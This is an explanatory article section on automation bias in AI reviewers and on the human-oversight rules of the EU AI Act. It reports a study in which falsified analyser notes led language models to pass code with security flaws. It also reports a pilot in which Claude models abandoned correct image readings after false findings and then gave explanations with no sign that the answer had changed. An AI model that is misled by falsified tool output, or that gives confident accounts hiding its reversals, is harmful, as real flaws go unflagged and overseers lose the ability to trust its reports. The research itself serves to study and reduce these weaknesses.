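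### When the reviewer is another AI

AI could do some of the reviewing, since a program doesn't get bored after 3,000 cases. But AI reviewers often rely on other software and, like people, can give its output too much weight.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on computer code. They used 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program), each pair made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Language models judged whether each function was safe, with the help of notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser might report that the code checks a number before using it. Liu and Gao falsified some notes to indicate that a missing check was present, and others to indicate that an existing check was missing.

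False assurances did far more harm than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same part of the code, false assurances lowered the share of real flaws detected by 11 percentage points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study similarly did worse when the software missed a cancer and better when it raised a false alarm.

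Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. In an earlier trial with 30 pairs, one model judged 11 correctly when given the analyser's facts, but only five or six when given the same facts as a checklist. It was more likely to declare code safe after working through the list. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes were false. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance. All the models judged functions in isolation, so they may behave differently when they can see the rest of the program.

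Roy and colleagues ran a small pilot on medical images. Four of Anthropic's Claude models answered yes-or-no questions from the image alone. Each model then received a false finding, either as the result of an image-analysis tool that it could choose to use or as a statement by a radiologist, and answered again. The last two columns give the share of correct first answers that the model abandoned:

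| Model | Correct first answers | After false tool result | After false statement by radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

The more advanced models resisted the faulty tool much better, but partly because they ignored it. Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false result in those cases. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which protects against wrong results but also loses the benefit of correct ones. All four models usually deferred to the supposed radiologist, possibly because the statement came from a human or because it arrived as an ordinary message that the model couldn't avoid reading. The exact percentages mean little because the test used only 20 questions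 instead of the 251 that Roy and colleagues had planned.

When the models abandoned a correct answer, their explanations almost never included the conflict between the new finding and their earlier reading. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm and then, after the false statement, reported that the curve was gone. A person who read only the second explanation would see a confident account of the image, with no sign that the answer had changed. Saving the model's first answer would expose the change, just as recording a clinician's first reading does. A hospital that wants an AI to catch radiologists' mistakes should also have it read the image before it sees their report.

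### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include most AI medical devices, such as diagnostic imaging software, because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The Act should therefore cover fracture software used in the EU, but not in England.

The law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The developer must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the only psychological bias that the Act names. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in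 a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses, and it doesn't apply to X-rays.

None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, in areas such as education and asylum.

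Medical devices may end up largely exempt from the AI Act under a reform of medical-device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School, warns that the Act's safeguards would no longer systematically apply to devices unless the Commission reintroduced them. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, said exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

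Even where Article 14 applies, the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness is an internal state, and fear that developers will try to meet the duty by just adding a warning to the instructions. They argue that courts should instead ask whether a developer's measures reduce the bias. Article 14 is addressed to developers, but the hospital or company that uses the system controls much of what causes automation bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier think that these organisations plausibly share the duty.

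A single decision is rarely enough to prove that the bias occurred. An unsure nurse who followed usually reliable software may have acted sensibly even if its mark was false. In other fields, people may not even agree on the right outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that a common fairness test requires. An overseer could still reasonably judge the selection fair, so nobody could say for certain whether the overseer had missed an error.

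Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. A developer worried about being blamed for automation bias might design the system so that people overrule it more often, which would lead them to reject more correct results. If the software is wrong on 1% of cases, rejecting those correct results could easily do more harm than the bias itself.

They expect courts to rely mainly on expert testimony, which could draw on records such as how long each decision took. Those times are weak evidence because physicians in one chest X-ray experiment spent almost as long on correct advice as on wrong advice. An audit that included first readings would be better evidence because it would show the staff's catch and under-reliance rates. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and those standards could also require these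 figures. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, which covers developers' quality management, and the rest are still in development.
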